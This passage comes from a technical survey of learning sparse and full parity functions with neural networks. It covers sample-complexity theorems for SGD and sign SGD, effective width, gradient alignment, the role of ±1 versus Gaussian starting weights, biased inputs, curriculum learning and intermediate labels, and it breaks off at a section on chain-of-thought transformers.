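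The experiments didn't measure how the smallest sufficient dataset grows with n and k, so they support a trade-off between width and data, but not the exponents in the theorems. Near the boundary between success and failure, many runs showed grokking, fitting the training set early but learning to label new strings only much later. At some widths, networks succeeded, failed and then succeeded again as the dataset grew, which the theory doesn't predict. The dataset sizes at which this happened depended on weight decay, and the effect faded in wider networks.

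Edelman and colleagues tested the lottery explanation in a smaller experiment. They trained a network of 100 neurons, each with two non-zero starting weights, on the parity of five relevant bits among 50. They then kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset those neurons to their starting weights and trained them alone. These five learned quickly, while most sets of five neurons with new random starting weights did not, so the advantage came from the starting weights rather than the particular examples.

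This seems at odds with Barak and colleagues' finding that, beyond a moderate width, extra neurons hardly changed the typical training time. But their networks had dense starting weights and an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Under those conditions, an average neuron can gather enough signal if it trains for long enough, so a lucky neuron probably matters less than it does with a small fixed dataset.

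### The fewest examples known to suffice

For two hidden bits, Glasgow proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that n examples are enough, up to a power of log n. The proof covers plain minibatch SGD that trains both layers of a ReLU network at the same time on the logistic loss, which is close to what practitioners use. The width can be as small as a power of log n. Training takes a power of log n steps, each on a batch of slightly more than n fresh examples.

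The network starts with small weights, near a saddle point of the loss. While its output is close to 0, the neurons evolve almost independently, and in many of them the part of the weight vector that points in a useful direction grows exponentially. A neuron with a large useful part then gains a larger output weight, which speeds up the growth of its input weights. These neurons outgrow the others, so only a small fraction of neurons need to align with the relevant bits at first. Training only the first layer would not produce this feedback.

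Kernel methods need on the order of n² examples for the same task. Earlier proofs showed that neural networks could learn it from order n examples, but they required infinite or exponentially large widths, or changes to the architecture and training. Glasgow's theorem applies only to very large inputs, because it requires n to be at least exp((1/ε)ᶜ), for an unspecified constant C, to guarantee an error of ε. Even if C were 1, guaranteeing an error of 10% would require about 22,000 input bits.

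For general k, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* proves the best count for a narrow network, about n^(k−1) examples up to powers of log n, using sign SGD. The hidden layer has a width exponential in k but nearly independent of n, the activation is zᵏ, the loss is the correlation loss, and the output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. Training takes only about k log n steps, each on a batch of about n^(k−1) fresh examples.

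The proof keeps track of individual weights, which start at +1 or −1.

1. With exact gradients, an irrelevant weight gets no signal, so weight decay shrinks it towards 0 at a constant rate.
2. A relevant weight gets a signal proportional to the product of the neuron's other k − 1 relevant weights.
3. In about half of the neurons, this signal pushes every relevant weight away from 0. The push from the sign update exactly balances the pull of weight decay, so these weights stay at +1 or −1.
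4. In the other neurons the signal has the opposite direction, and all the weights shrink.

After k log n steps, almost nothing remains except the relevant weights of the useful neurons, and the sum of those neurons' outputs has the sign of the parity. The batch must be large enough that the sampled gradient leads to the same update as the exact one. The signal is about n^(−(k−1)/2) relative to the scale of the gradient, and estimating the gradient precisely enough to detect it takes about n^(k−1) examples. The updates also ignore gradient entries below a threshold, so random errors don't move the irrelevant weights.

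Learning from n^(k−1) examples doesn't break the SQ limit of nᵏ. Each example gives a derivative for each of a neuron's n input weights, so the total number of derivatives is still of order nᵏ. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) describe both this result and Glasgow's as matching the SQ lower bounds in *Learning High-Degree Parities*.

The table compares guarantees for general k. It omits logarithmic factors in the number of examples, and constants that depend on k and the permitted error.

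| Method | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, dense starting weights, ReLU | exponential in k | n^(k+1) | n |
| Gradient descent, over-sparse starting weights, ReLU | (n/s)ᵏ | s^(k−1) · n² | constant |
| Sign SGD, activation zᵏ | exponential in k | n^(k−1) | log n |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics | eⁿ | n | eⁿ |
| Any fixed kernel | any | at least nᵏ | any |

Mean-field Langevin dynamics, a form of noisy gradient descent on extremely wide layers, needs few examples but an infeasible amount of computation. A fixed kernel needs at least nᵏ examples to reach a low squared error, and neither more neurons nor more training reduces that number.

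Sign SGD could lose its advantage if the inputs were rotated, because taking the sign of each gradient entry favours the coordinate axes, and the relevant directions for sparse parity lie along those axes. Glasgow's proof for plain SGD works for any rotation of the inputs. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound* also leaves open whether networks with more common activations, such as ReLU, can reach the same count.

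### Could ordinary training need fewer?

The SQ lower bounds allow a learner to use the average of any quantity computed from an example. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is often just a correlation, which is the average of the label times some function of the input. With labels y of +1 or −1, any quantity q(x, y) equals ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½y[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]. The first part doesn't involve the label, and the second is the label times a function of x. Every statistical query therefore reduces to a correlation, so transforming the label gives no advantage.

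Transforming a real-valued label can produce a correlation that the original label lacks. If z is a hidden weighted sum of Gaussian inputs and the label is z³ − 3z, the label has no correlation with z or z², but its square correlates with z². *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) attributes the gap between general and correlational queries mainly to transformations like this one. Squaring doesn't help with parity, because the square of a ±1 label is always 1.

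Bounds on correlational queries also limit every other SQ learner of parities. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) shows that if a learner asks Q correlational queries with error τ about a random parity of k bits, the chance that the answers give it any information is at most of order Q/(τ² · nᵏ). The bound of Edelman and colleagues has the same form, with r · T in place of Q.

Neither theorem covers ordinary SGD, because both allow errors chosen to hide the target. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that researchers conjecture that a network of fixed width and depth needs about n^(k−1) online steps if its starting weights favour no direction, though this has been proved only under additional assumptions. It also mentions a conjecture that the optimal number of examples is of order n^(k/2). If that is true, training on a stream of fresh examples wastes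 data whenever k is more than 2.

A newer result, for a close relative of sparse parity, does not rely on an adversary. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, analysed plain SGD with one fresh example per step and no added noise. Each update to a neuron's input weights is a multiple of the current input. If the multiplier were constant, the weights after T steps would be the sum of T random vectors. The length of the weight vector would grow like √(T · n), but its component in any one relevant direction would grow only like √T. That component's share of the length would therefore stay near 1/√n, no more than in a random vector.

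In real training, the multiplier depends on the current example and all the earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir proved that SGD still stays close to this random walk while the population gradient is weak, provided that rare, very large gradients don't dominate. SGD therefore needs about n^(k−1) examples to learn a product of k smooth, bounded functions, each applied to a different hidden direction of Gaussian inputs. The theorem allows deep networks but assumes the correlation loss, a learning rate of at most about 1/√n and a first layer much narrower than n. The result is evidence that n^(k−1) is a real limit of this kind of training, but it doesn't prove the conjecture for bits because its inputs are Gaussian.

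### Trading neurons for precision and time

Counting parameters overstates what a wide layer can contribute, because neurons that compute the same function provide the same information. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with effective width, the smallest number of independent functions whose weighted sums approximate every neuron's output to a chosen accuracy. For example, a thousand copies of one neuron have an effective width of 1.

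Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer and learners that don't change that layer as long as every gradient entry they receive is 0. As before, an adversary may alter each entry by up to τ. To detect a parity of k bits, such a learner must start with an effective width of order n^(k−1) · τ², up to logarithmic factors. Singh and colleagues also showed that this width is enough, using neurons that each take a small pool of s inputs. With about (n/s)^(k−1) · log n such neurons, a single gradient reveals the whole set S. The number of neurons needed ranges from about k when gradients are very precise to about n^(k−1) when their error is constant.

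Averaging over N fresh examples gives an error of about 1/√N. Substituting this for τ yields a simple rule:

examples × effective width ≈ n^(k−1).

For three relevant bits among 1,000, the number of examples times the effective width is about a million, ignoring constants. A network could use 10,000 examples and an effective width of 100, or 1,000 examples and an effective width of 1,000. The rule agrees with the parameter bound of Edelman and colleagues, because each neuron has n input weights, and multiplying n^(k−1) by n gives nᵏ.

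The matching limits hold for a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. Reversing a weight's sign doesn't change the strength of a parity's signal, but it can change how many independent functions the neurons compute. When the signs are included, the proved minimum is lower by a factor of n, and Singh and colleagues don't know whether a network could take advantage of the difference.

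Trading width for time relies on the further assumption that every training step adds about the same amount of new information. If so, the effective width summed over all steps should reach about n^(k−1) before the network succeeds. Singh and colleagues tested this with three relevant bits among 5, 7, 9 or 11. The sums varied much less with the scale of the starting weights than the effective width at any one moment did, and dividing them by n² made the curves for the four sizes roughly coincide. This is weak evidence for the exponent, because n only about doubled, the largest problem had only 165 candidate sets, and the method gives only an upper estimate of effective width.

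With ten input bits, networks with a larger average effective width fitted their training examples in fewer steps, close to the predicted trade-off. The time to label new strings correctly stopped improving beyond a certain width and then got longer. Singh and colleagues suspect that a rich enough layer lets the output weights fit the examples before the hidden neurons have found S, which leaves little error to drive further learning. Runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to the prediction. Edelman and colleagues used weight decay in all their parity runs, which may be why they found that extra width did no harm.

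## Why is the parity of all the bits hard too?

The limits on gradient descent described so far require the target to be one of many candidates, but there is only one parity of all n bits. The variance bound G²/|H| becomes G², which rules out nothing, and a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs no queries because it can output its only candidate. Yet networks fail on full parity too. Tesauro and Janssens saw training time grow about fourfold with each added bit on this task, and Shoshani and Shamir note that in practice it is no easier than parities of fewer bits.

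Parities that leave out only a few bits raise the same problem. With 50 bits there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 of them, but only 1,225 ways to choose 48, so counting candidates gives only a weak argument that these parities are hard to learn.

A program that always outputs the parity of its input "learns" full parity without any data. A theorem showing that a single fixed function is hard to learn therefore has to specify the network, its starting weights and the training method.

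### Borrowing difficulty from similar targets

In 2022 Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera showed how to extend a hardness result from a class of targets to a single target. The random starting weights usually have the same distribution for every input, so training is as likely to succeed on the parity of the first 25 of 50 bits as on the parity of any other 25. If a network can't learn the parity of a typical set of 25 bits, it can't learn the parity of the first 25 either. The argument fails for the parity of all 50 bits, because reordering the bits doesn't change that function.

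Other symmetries don't help. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) applied the idea to the Möbius function from number theory, which is 0 for whole numbers with a repeated prime factor and otherwise +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Pozdnyakov proved that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of any depth, with Gaussian starting weights, can't learn this function from a number's digits in polynomially many steps.

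For binary digits written as ±1, the symmetry is flipping the signs of inputs, which leaves the distribution of Gaussian weights unchanged. The resulting bound depends on the target's largest squared Fourier coefficient, which is tiny for the Möbius function when there are enough digits. For full parity, flipping inputs can only change the sign of the whole function, so the largest squared coefficient is 1, the maximum possible, and the bound does not rule out perfect learning.

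### Why Gaussian weights can't count

Shoshani and Shamir analyzed the gradient itself instead. As in the majority neuron, the signal for an input weight is a Fourier coefficient of the function that indicates whether the hidden unit is on. They proved that if a unit has Gaussian weights and no bias, its squared coefficient on any set of k ≥ 2 bits averages less than 6·exp(−k/4). A similar bound holds with biases.

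The case of three bits shows why random weights weaken the signal. In about 65% of Gaussian draws, one weight is larger in absolute value than the other two combined. Its bit alone then decides whether the unit is on, so the unit has no correlation with the parity of all three bits. In the other 35%, the unit computes the majority of the three bits, possibly with some flipped, and its correlation with the parity has size ¼. A unit with weights of ±1 always computes such a majority, so its correlation always has size ¼.

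The proof for general k has four steps.

1. The square of an average over inputs equals an average over two independent inputs, x and y. The quantity to bound is therefore the average of parity(x) · parity(y) times the chance that a random unit is on for both.
2. That chance depends only on the angle between x and y. It is ½ when they point the same way and 0 when they are opposite, and it changes in proportion to the angle in between. The angle depends only on the fraction of bits on which x and y agree.
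3. Let u be the average of the n products xᵢyᵢ. The chance can be written as a sum of powers of u. A power below k contains only products of fewer than k bit pairs, so at least one pair from S is missing, and its contribution averages zero against the two parities.
4. Only powers of k and above remain. Two random inputs agree on about half their bits, so u is usually close to zero and its high powers are tiny.

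The second step also gives exact values when S contains all the bits. The table compares the typical size (root mean square) of a Gaussian unit's coefficient with that of a unit whose weights are all ±1.

| Number of bits | Weights ±1 | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 0.156 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 0.137 | 0.012 |

With Gaussian weights, each extra pair of bits more than halves the coefficient. If that trend continues, the coefficient is below 0.00001 at 31 bits, and a learner would need more than 10 billion examples to distinguish it from random error. With ±1 weights, the coefficient at 31 bits is 0.072, which a learner could detect with about 200 examples.

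### From small gradients to a random walk

A small average gradient doesn't prove that training fails, because training might reach one of the rare weight settings where the gradient is large, such as all weights equal to 1. Shoshani and Shamir ruled out this possibility for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on the correlation loss by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step.

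The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one in which every gradient shorter than exp(−k/18) is set to exactly zero. The noise makes the two runs almost indistinguishable. In the imaginary run, the weights follow a random walk until they enter a region with larger gradients. A Gaussian random walk has no preferred direction, so the bound on average coefficients applies at each step. The chance of entering such a region is therefore at most exp(−k/18) per step. The final loss is then within exp(−k/18) of 0, the loss of a network that always outputs 0.

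The result covers any fixed S that is large enough, including all n bits, but the theorem needs far more bits than the experiments used. For full parity with a hidden layer of n + 1 units, starting weights with variance 1/n and 1,000 training steps, its conditions require about 1,120 bits. This is partly because the bound on the coefficients is loose. At 31 bits it allows a typical size of 0.05, several thousand times the estimate above. Small gradients are therefore a plausible explanation for failures at a few dozen bits, even though the theorem doesn't apply to inputs that short.

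The noise is also much stronger than in ordinary training. Each step adds noise as large as the starting weights, so after 1,000 steps the accumulated noise is about 32 times their size.

### Starting from plus or minus one

Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, showed that standard SGD can learn functions that depend only on the number of ones, such as parity and majority, if the starting weights are well chosen. One such choice is to set every first-layer weight to 1, so that each neuron's weighted sum counts the ones in the input. The paper also reported that a network can't learn parity from random starting weights.

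Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn the parity of all the bits from a random start if each first-layer weight is exactly +1 or −1. In the simplest version, training changes only the output weights, which start at 0.

1. Let r be a unit's pattern of ±1 weights. If r and the input x differ in m places, the unit's total input, before any bias, is n − 2m. The parity of x is the parity of r, with its sign flipped if m is odd. The total therefore determines the parity, once r is known.
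2. The unit's output has a correlation of order 1/√n with the label. Its sign depends on the parity of r.
3. One gradient step on the correlation loss sets each output weight in proportion to that correlation.
4. For any input x, the units' contributions now add up, on average over their patterns, to a positive multiple of the parity of x.

With two bits and no bias, each unit outputs 2 on the input that matches its pattern and 0 on the other three. The trained layer is then a lookup table in which each unit pushes the output toward the parity of its own pattern.

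For longer inputs, individual contributions vary much more than their average, so the layer must be wide enough for the errors to cancel on all 2ⁿ inputs. With a clipped ReLU, which stops rising at 5, the layer needs a width of order n². An ordinary ReLU can output values up to n + 1, and the proof requires a width of order n⁴. For 50 bits, these widths are 2,500 and about 6 million units, ignoring constants. In a test that trained only the output layer, clipped ReLU layers of width n² reached perfect accuracy. Ordinary ReLU layers of that width did not, and Abbe and colleagues suspect that they would need a width of only n³ or n^3.5.

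They also proved that SGD on the hinge loss learns full parity in polynomially many steps, for any input distribution, when both layers are trained. In both proofs, the starting features already contain the answer and the output layer only has to combine them, so there is no search for the relevant bits.

The one-step proof extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, a, but the sufficient width for ReLU units rises to order n^(4 + a) for even a and n^(5 + a) for odd a. If the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with n, there are again enough candidate parities for the class-wide argument, and Abbe and Sandon's limits apply to any starting weights that are symmetric across the inputs. The table uses 50 bits to illustrate what the theory predicts for large n.

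| Bits that count | Possible sets | Start from ±1 | Start from Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 19,600 | learns | learns |
| 25 of 50 | 126 trillion | fails | fails |
| 48 of 50 | 1,225 | learns | fails |
| 50 of 50 | 1 | learns | fails |

In experiments on parities of three and five bits among 50, the starting weights made no significant difference. The difficulty there is finding S, and a unit that counts all 50 bits helps little with that.

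*Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) argues that the distribution of random strings with even parity is hard to learn. The argument adds n irrelevant random bits to each string, then applies an SQ bound to the many possible positions of the n relevant bits among the 2n. It assumes that a method able to learn the original distribution could also learn it with the extra bits. The second and fourth rows of the ±1 column also show that this assumption is false for predicting parity from ±1 weights, since the network learns the parity of all n bits but not the parity of n bits hidden among 2n.

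### Gradient alignment

To prove that Gaussian weights fail, Abbe and colleagues needed a measure that works for a single target. Their measure, the gradient alignment, is the squared distance between two population gradients at the starting weights, averaged over the random choice of those weights. One gradient is computed with the true labels and the other with labels decided by coin flips. If the gradient alignment is tiny, the first training step is almost the same as it would be with the coin-flip labels, which contain nothing to learn.

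With the correlation loss, coin-flip labels give a population gradient of exactly zero. Training on them with noisy gradient descent is therefore a random walk away from the starting weights. Suppose the alignment stays below ε when Gaussian noise of any size up to the walk's total is added to the starting weights. After T steps with gradient noise τ, the theorem gives

accuracy ≤ ½ + T√ε / (2τ).

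For example, with ε = 10⁻²⁰, τ = 0.01 and a million steps, the accuracy is at most 50.5%. The theorem applies to any input distribution, any target with two labels and any network, however deep, whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer.

If the starting weights are Gaussian, adding Gaussian noise only changes the scale of their distribution, so in a ReLU network the alignment only has to be checked once, at the start. Abbe and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer, the alignment is exponentially small in n for any fixed parity of at least half the bits. Noisy gradient descent then stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponential in n. Their result doesn't require the noise to be as large as the starting weights, which Shoshani and Shamir's theorem does.

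### Between exact and noisy weights

The two results leave open how close to ±1 the initial weights have to be. Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight before training. With the hinge loss, the network still learns full parity if σ is at most a constant divided by n. With the correlation loss, it fails if σ is above some fixed but unspecified constant. The proofs don't cover noise levels in between.

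A rough calculation suggests that the gradient signal starts to fade when the noise in the weights has a standard deviation σ of around 1/√n. When weights are exactly ±1, a unit's total input moves in steps of 2 and the parity flips at every step, so the parity is a wave with period 4. Noise in the weights blurs the total by about σ√n, and averaging the wave over this blur shrinks it by a factor of exp(−1.23σ²n). The factor is close to 1 when σ is 1/n, but exponentially small in n for any constant σ. This calculation covers only the gradient at the start of training.

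| Noise σ | Signal left at 50 bits | Signal left at 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.005% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | about 10⁻⁸ % |

The experiments fit this pattern. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units on full parity, using SGD with batches of 64, the hinge loss and seven random seeds per setting. They rescaled the starting weights so that each neuron's input had the same variance in every version. At 50 bits, accuracy fell as σ rose, though the networks still learned something at σ = 0.1 and 0.2. At 100, 150 and 200 bits, learning at a fixed σ became hard. The 50-bit results followed the same pattern whether the training set was fixed or each step used fresh examples, and a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss behaved similarly.

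Uniform noise had much the same effect as Gaussian noise. More surprisingly, other simple sets of starting weights failed. One experiment drew weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Flipping a bit always flips the parity, but with these weights it changes the total by either 2 or 4, so the total no longer determines the parity. Another experiment set a fifth, a third or half of the ±1 weights to zero. A unit that isn't connected to every bit has no correlation with full parity, and with a fifth of the weights at zero, only about one unit in 70,000 would be connected to all 50 bits. Edelman and colleagues found that such sparse starting weights help with sparse parities, where a unit does better without connections to most inputs.

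### What the proofs leave out

The limits for whole networks all assume the correlation loss. The random-walk proof requires the weights to stay spread evenly in all directions, and they may not under the squared loss, which includes a term that makes hidden units influence one another. For a single ReLU neuron, the extra term mostly shrinks the weights, which let Shoshani and Shamir prove a limit for the squared loss. When k is even and at least 4, one neuron can lower the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but under noisy gradient descent the loss stays exponentially close to 1. For the hinge loss there is only numerical evidence. Abbe and colleagues computed the alignment of a single neuron for up to 40 bits. It seemed to fall as a power of n with ±1 initial weights and much faster with Gaussian ones, and a few steps of training on random labels didn't raise it.

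A smaller gap remains for deep networks. The alignment theorem covers them, but nobody has yet bounded the alignment of full parity in a deep network. Furman and colleagues found their almost flat region on full parity itself, which suggests a similar difficulty in deep models, although the tree networks they studied have no ReLU units.

The training method matters more. Both theorems assume that gradient descent uses the full population gradient plus Gaussian noise, though the alignment proof also extends to large batches. Neither covers Adam or other adaptive optimisers. Plain SGD adds no noise, so its only gradient errors come from sampling batches. Barzilai and Shamir show that this difference matters in a simple case where the label is one of the n input bits. An SQ bound that allows adversarial errors in the gradient predicts that a learner needs a number of examples polynomial in n,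 but SGD on a simple sparse network finds the right bit from about log n examples.

Barzilai and Shamir also proved a limit for plain SGD on a close relative of full parity. Parity is a wave in the sum of the bits, and their target is a sine wave of a weighted sum of n Gaussian inputs, where the weight vector has Euclidean length √n (all ones, for instance). Starting from Gaussian weights, a network with one hidden layer of polynomial width makes almost no progress for exp(n^(1/3)) steps, even if its hidden units are sine waves. The theorem holds for each fixed weighted sum, so it doesn't need a class of targets. It assumes one fresh example per step, the correlation loss and a learning rate of at most 1/n, and it applies only when n is large enough. At 1,000 inputs, exp(n^(1/3)) is about 22,000 steps, but at 50 inputs it is only about 40.

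Whether full parity on bits is hard for plain SGD remains an open question. Networks can learn it from starting weights of ±1 because bits then change a unit's total in equal steps, which Gaussian inputs don't do. Any proof of hardness must also exclude Abbe and Sandon's network, which learns parities by making SGD carry out another algorithm. Barzilai and Shamir's proof requires that rare, very large gradients not dominate training. Abbe and Sandon's network violates this condition because some of its neurons stop receiving any gradient. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures, but nobody has yet identified that class.

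## What makes a parity easier to learn?

Nearly all the limits described so far assume that every input string is equally likely and that the label is only the final parity. The task designer chooses both, and changing either can let an ordinary network learn a parity that it otherwise could not. Sparse or ±1 starting weights, which help with some parities, only strengthen a signal that the task already contains. Uneven inputs, a good order of examples, labels for intermediate steps and simpler terms in the target all add a new signal, but they also reveal part of the answer, some much more than others.

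### Uneven bits

Suppose each bit is independently +1 with probability 75% and −1 with probability 25%, so its mean is 0.5. The label is the product of three hidden bits, so its mean is 0.5³ = 0.125. To test whether a bit is related to the label, a learner can compute their covariance. This is the average of their product minus 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625, the value that average would have if the two were unrelated.

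- If the bit is relevant, it cancels and leaves the product of the two other relevant bits, which averages 0.25. The covariance is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.
- If the bit is irrelevant, the product contains four different bits and averages 0.0625. The covariance is 0.

On uniform bits, both covariances are 0. Here, 400 examples reduce the random error in each covariance to about 0.04, so the learner can identify the three relevant bits among 50 by comparing covariances. It can test the bits one at a time instead of guessing a whole set.

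For bits with mean μ, the covariance of a relevant bit with the label is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), which does not depend on n. It shrinks as k grows unless the bias grows too. With 20 relevant bits, a mean of 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.0000014, while a mean of 0.95 gives 0.037, which is large enough to detect with about a thousand examples. When almost all the bits are +1, a single −1 among the relevant ones often decides the label.

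*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) compares training the same network, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, on uniform and biased inputs to learn a parity of five bits among 128. Training failed completely on the uniform inputs and converged to a perfect solution on the biased ones.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) proved more by using a less natural distribution. Half of their examples are uniform. In the other half, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random. Because k is odd, the label in this second half equals every relevant bit, so each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label over the whole distribution. They proved that the first gradient step gives some hidden units roughly equal weights on the relevant bits and almost no weight on the others. Further training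 then combines these units to compute the parity correctly on both halves.

As with the kernel limits described earlier, fixed features fail here unless the number of features or the size of their weights is exponential in k. Otherwise, for k up to n/16, at least one target gives them a hinge loss of about ½ or more. A classifier that copies one relevant bit has a loss of about ½.

The positive theorem covers only very large inputs, because k may grow no faster than the tenth root of n, which is about 8 when n is a billion. The distribution also lets a learner find S without labels, because two relevant bits agree in 75% of the examples and any other pair agrees in 50%.

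### Inputs that come in clusters

A parity can also be easier to learn when its inputs depend on one another. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies labels that depend on a few hidden bits, each uniformly random. The learner sees only n noisy inputs, divided into one cluster per hidden bit. In the simplest version, each input is a copy of its cluster's hidden bit, flipped with a fixed probability.

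Suppose the label is the parity of three hidden bits, and each hidden bit has a cluster of 100 inputs that are copies of it, each flipped with probability 0.2. All values are ±1. No single input or pair of inputs correlates with the label, but the product of three inputs, one from each cluster, has a correlation of 0.6³ = 0.216 with it. A million of the 4.5 million possible triples have this correlation, whereas in an ordinary sparse parity of three bits among 300, only one triple correlates with the label. A neuron can also sum a whole cluster. The sum is about 60 times the hidden bit, with a random error of about 8, so its sign almost always matches the hidden bit.

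Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn any function of a fixed number of hidden bits from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log n. Training takes one step on the first layer and then fits the output weights. The theorem requires every cluster to carry a fixed share of the signal, and it uses a polynomial activation whose degree is exponential in the number of hidden bits. A second theorem covers ReLU units that all start with equal weights, but its condition on the target excludes the parity of three hidden bits, for the same reason that the majority neuron gets no signal when k is odd.

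In their experiments, a network of 1,000 ReLU units learned this parity with ordinary training of both layers together. The number of examples it needed levelled off as n grew, but rose as the flip probability approached ½, where the inputs become pure noise. They also classified cells by gene activity and found that accuracy hardly changed once the network used 200 or more genes. The three cell types are easy to separate, so this result supports the idea that redundant inputs add little difficulty, but it does not test anything like a parity.

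### Easy examples first

A network that trains only on biased bits can find S, the set of relevant bits, and still fail to learn the parity. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that such networks reach zero training loss but make many errors on uniform strings. Suppose S has 20 bits, each equal to +1 with probability 39/40. In 91% of the training strings, at most one relevant bit is −1, and on those strings the label equals 1 minus twice the number of relevant −1s. A network can therefore fit most of its training data with a linear function, but that function doesn't compute the parity of a uniform string, which has about ten relevant −1s.

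Cornacchia and Mossel proposed a curriculum, in which easier examples come first. Training starts on biased strings, which reveal S, and then moves to uniform strings, from which the output layer learns how the parity alternates. They tested this on the 20-bit parity above, with 100 hidden ReLU units and batches of 1,024 examples. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 bits among 100, far too many to search.

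With the two-stage curriculum, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform strings stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and dropped quickly after the switch. When the bias shrank gradually instead, the error fell slowly. Without a curriculum, the network had learned nothing after 25,000 epochs.

Training is slow when the input bits have too little bias or too much. On a parity of ten bits among 100, training took more than 100,000 steps both when the probability that an input bit was +1 was near ½ and when it was 0.999. At 0.999, about 99% of the labels are +1, so few examples carry information about S.

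A two-stage curriculum can provably learn parities of any even number k of the n input bits, including when k grows with n, using computation polynomial in n. Noisy gradient descent on uniformly random strings instead needs computation that grows as n to a power proportional to k. One version of the curriculum uses the hinge loss and about n¹⁹ operations. That is 10³⁸ for 100 bits, so the result is useful only for showing how the computation grows with n. Another version uses about n³k⁸ operations and a less common loss, based on the covariance between the output and the label. Both versions train one layer at a time.

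A curriculum with a fixed number of stages can also fail. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets that equal one parity on strings with few ones and a different parity on strings with more. If the early stages contain only strings of the first type, they provide no information about the second parity. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that for every curriculum with a bounded number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some target of this kind. They conjecture that changing the bias continuously would solve the problem.

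The main practical limitation of this curriculum is that it needs a source of labels for strings drawn from any chosen distribution. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed this requirement by using a single dataset. A small fraction of its strings are sparse, meaning they contain few −1s, and the rest are drawn uniformly at random. The network trains first on the sparse strings, which are identified by counting −1s, and then on the whole dataset.

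Reordering the examples helps because uniform strings dilute the signal. If 1% of the strings are sparse, averaging over the whole dataset makes the difference between relevant and irrelevant bits 100 times smaller, so detecting it takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples as it would with a purely sparse dataset. Training on the sparse strings alone avoids the dilution, and the dataset only has to be about 100 times as large.

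They tested this on a parity of five bits among 100. The sparse strings had an average of one −1, and the network had four hidden layers, all trained together. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed, most clearly when 1% of the strings were sparse. When each step used fresh examples, the number of steps with the curriculum did not depend on the fraction of sparse strings, but without the curriculum it rose as that fraction fell. When half the strings were sparse, the curriculum slowed training.

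The theorem bounds the number of training steps, not the number of examples. If fewer than about 1 in n⁴ strings are sparse and k is at least 6, the curriculum needs about n steps, while noisy SGD on the unordered data needs at least about n². This holds for every fully connected network with about n parameters. The proof assumes that the batch size is at least the inverse square of the fraction of strings that are sparse, which for 100 bits is at least 10¹⁶ examples per step. The experiments are therefore better evidence that curricula help in practice.

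### Labels for the steps in between

People preparing the data sometimes know the intermediate results as well as the final answer. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz et al.) tests how much such results help. Each input was a group of k small images, each showing one straight line. An image had the label +1 if its line sloped upwards and −1 if it sloped downwards, and the group's label was the product of the k image labels. One network scored each image, and a second combined the scores.

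In end-to-end training, the networks received only the label of the group. They learned the task for groups of one or two images but made no progress in 20,000 iterations on groups of three or more. When training also used the label of each image, 2,500 iterations were enough for every group size tested, up to four.

The group label depends on every image, so the network doesn't have to search for the relevant inputs. A rough calculation suggests that the difficulty comes from a training signal that shrinks as the number of images grows. Suppose the score for each image starts with a correlation of 0.1 with the correct image label. With only the group label, the direction in which training should change one image's score depends on the product of the other scores, so the signal is about 0.1 of its full strength with two images, 0.01 with three and 0.001 with four. With separate image labels,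 the signal has full strength for any number of images.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues again traced the failure to uninformative gradients, whereas an earlier study of a similar task had blamed local minima. But training does not always fail at three images. Daniely and Malach trained a network with one hidden layer to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits is even or odd. It received no labels for individual digits, yet it reached almost 80% accuracy, while models with fixed features did barely better than chance. The two experiments used different data, networks and optimisers, so the point at which end-to-end training fails depends on the setup.

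### A parity as a chain of two-bit products

Intermediate labels can also remove the search for relevant bits. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split a sparse parity into steps of two bits each. If the relevant bits are a, b, c and d, the steps are ab, cd and then ab · cd. A parity of k bits takes k − 1 steps. These steps are a simplified version of a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer.

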